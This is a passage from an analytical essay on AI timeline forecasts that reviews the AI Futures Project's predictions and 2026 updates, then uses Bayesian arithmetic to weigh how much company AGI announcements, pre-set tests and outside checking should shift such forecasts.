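The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this made their own forecast look worse. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared. Real time horizons had grown at 66 per cent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace their model implied.

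The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded most of the unmeasured predictions as on pace. It had correctly predicted that agents would be impressive, unreliable and useful mainly to specialists. But some of the predictions were easy, and the group admitted that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when the scenario was published.

The scenario allowed 21 months from April 2025 to the start of its rapid phase at the beginning of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would take 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), so the rapid phase would start at the end of 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029. At 75 per cent, the two dates would be August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, the group's own model put both dates later because it projected that growth in computing power and staff would slow.

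### What moved the forecasters in 2026

The group's forecasts changed direction during the year. In February, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could take over all coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The forecasts hardly moved in August, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two kinds of evidence from the companies, their revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Time horizons had been the forecasts' main input, and nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need before it could take over coding.

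The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

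Lifland and colleagues name METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their November update, although Brockman had also welcomed the "AGI era" since their August one. METR, an outside group, estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the speedup. From this, Lifland's group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The result changed their minds because their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a figure that high by November.

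The estimate could still be wrong. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Taking 80 per cent of a doubling as 2^0.8 gives 1.74, which matches the group's figure, and the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's range. The group's simple extrapolations agree fairly well, with dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But METR's study and Anthropic's own record of how much research it has automated both cover only Anthropic. If the company is unusual, or METR misjudged it, several of the extrapolations will be wrong together.

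### What one announcement is worth

How much an announcement should change a forecast depends on how likely the company was to make it even if AGI were not near. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is near, and a 95 per cent chance that a company would announce this if it were true. Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI is near in 20, and the company announces it in 19 of those.

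AGI isn't near in the other 80 worlds. If the company would make the announcement anyway 60 per cent of the time, it does so in 48 of them. Someone who hears the announcement is then in one of 67 worlds, and AGI is near in 19 of those, or 28 per cent. If the company would make a false announcement only 10 per cent of the time, it does so in 8 worlds, and the chance that AGI is near rises to 19 in 27, or 70 per cent.

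With *f* for the false-announcement rate, the new probability is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × *f*).

| False-announcement rate | Chance that AGI is near, after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 95% | 20% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 96% |

If a company would make an announcement 95 per cent of the time whether or not it was making progress toward general intelligence, the announcement should not change a forecast. Altman's prediction that expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027 should change a forecast almost as little, because it is hard to imagine him withdrawing it.

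How often a company would make the announcement when AGI is near matters less. A company might keep AGI secret or fail to recognize it, and so make the announcement in only 14 of the 20 worlds where AGI is near. The results then fall from 28 to 23 per cent and from 70 to 64 per cent.

People can also learn from a company's silence, and when they expect an announcement, they learn more from silence than from the announcement itself. With the original numbers and a false-announcement rate of 60 per cent, the company stays quiet in one of the worlds where AGI is near and in 32 where it isn't. Silence would therefore cut the chance that AGI is near from 20 per cent to 3, a much bigger change than an announcement would bring.

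### What makes an announcement informative

Fixing the criteria in advance is the most direct way to reduce false announcements. Suppose AGI isn't near, and a company has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test that people would accept as a sign that it is. If the company has to name the test beforehand, its chance of making a false announcement is 10 per cent. If it can take nine such tests and announce whichever it passes, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent, provided the tests are independent. Real tests overlap, so the chance would rise less, but choosing the test afterwards can turn strong evidence into weak evidence even if every result is genuine. Amodei's forecast had this weakness on a small scale, since in October 2025 the same code was about half AI-written by one count and perhaps 90 per cent by another.

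Outside judges help at a later stage, by catching false announcements before anyone relies on them. A judge who stopped five out of six and let every true one through would cut a false-announcement rate of 60 per cent to 10. OpenAI's record in mathematics shows the difference outside checking can make. In October 2025 its staff posted their claims before hearing from mathematicians. When it announced a proof the following May, outsiders had already checked it, and the claim held. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that by October 2026, when OpenAI disproved a standard assumption about how long some hard computing problems take, it had already passed this and two other results to outside experts to complete.

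The company also has to run a real risk of failing. When Astra solved its ten problems, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success. Those failures make the ten solutions more impressive, because they show that the test was hard enough to fail. Altman has also acknowledged that OpenAI might fail completely to build its automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI ran little risk of missing its intern target, because it judged the result by its own loose definition.

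An announcement can meet all these conditions and still be weak evidence that AGI is near. Nobody doubts Astra's score on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI set the problems beforehand. But a model might reach that score even if AGI is far away. If the chance of reaching it is 95 per cent when AGI is near and 60 per cent when AGI is far away, a perfectly reliable report of the score raises a 20 per cent forecast that AGI is near to only 28 per cent. Checking can remove false claims about the score, but the 60 per cent depends on how closely mathematical ability is tied to general intelligence. Under the charter's definition of AGI, a result above 50 per cent on the Remote Labor Index would probably raise the forecast more, because it is harder to reach without being good at paid work.

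### Several statements from one company

Chen, Altman and Brockman all made claims about AGI within eight days, and a reader might treat these as three separate pieces of evidence. At a false-announcement rate of 60 per cent, each claim would then multiply the odds that AGI is near by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Three claims would raise a forecast of 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Five would raise it to 71 per cent, slightly above the result of a single announcement from a company with a false-announcement rate of 10 per cent.

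That calculation is valid only if each speaker was equally likely to speak whatever the others did. But the three were colleagues at one company who saw the same models and internal results and were preparing for the same launch. If the first statement made the other two certain to follow, those two add nothing and the forecast stays at 28 per cent. If instead each of the others would follow 98 per cent of the time when AGI is near and 90 per cent when it isn't, the forecast rises to 32 per cent.

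A second company's claim adds less evidence if it is a reaction to the first company's. Huang announced the arrival of AGI in a post about OpenAI's model, so most of his evidence was OpenAI's. Gowers, by contrast, had the whole unit distance proof and could have found a mistake in it.
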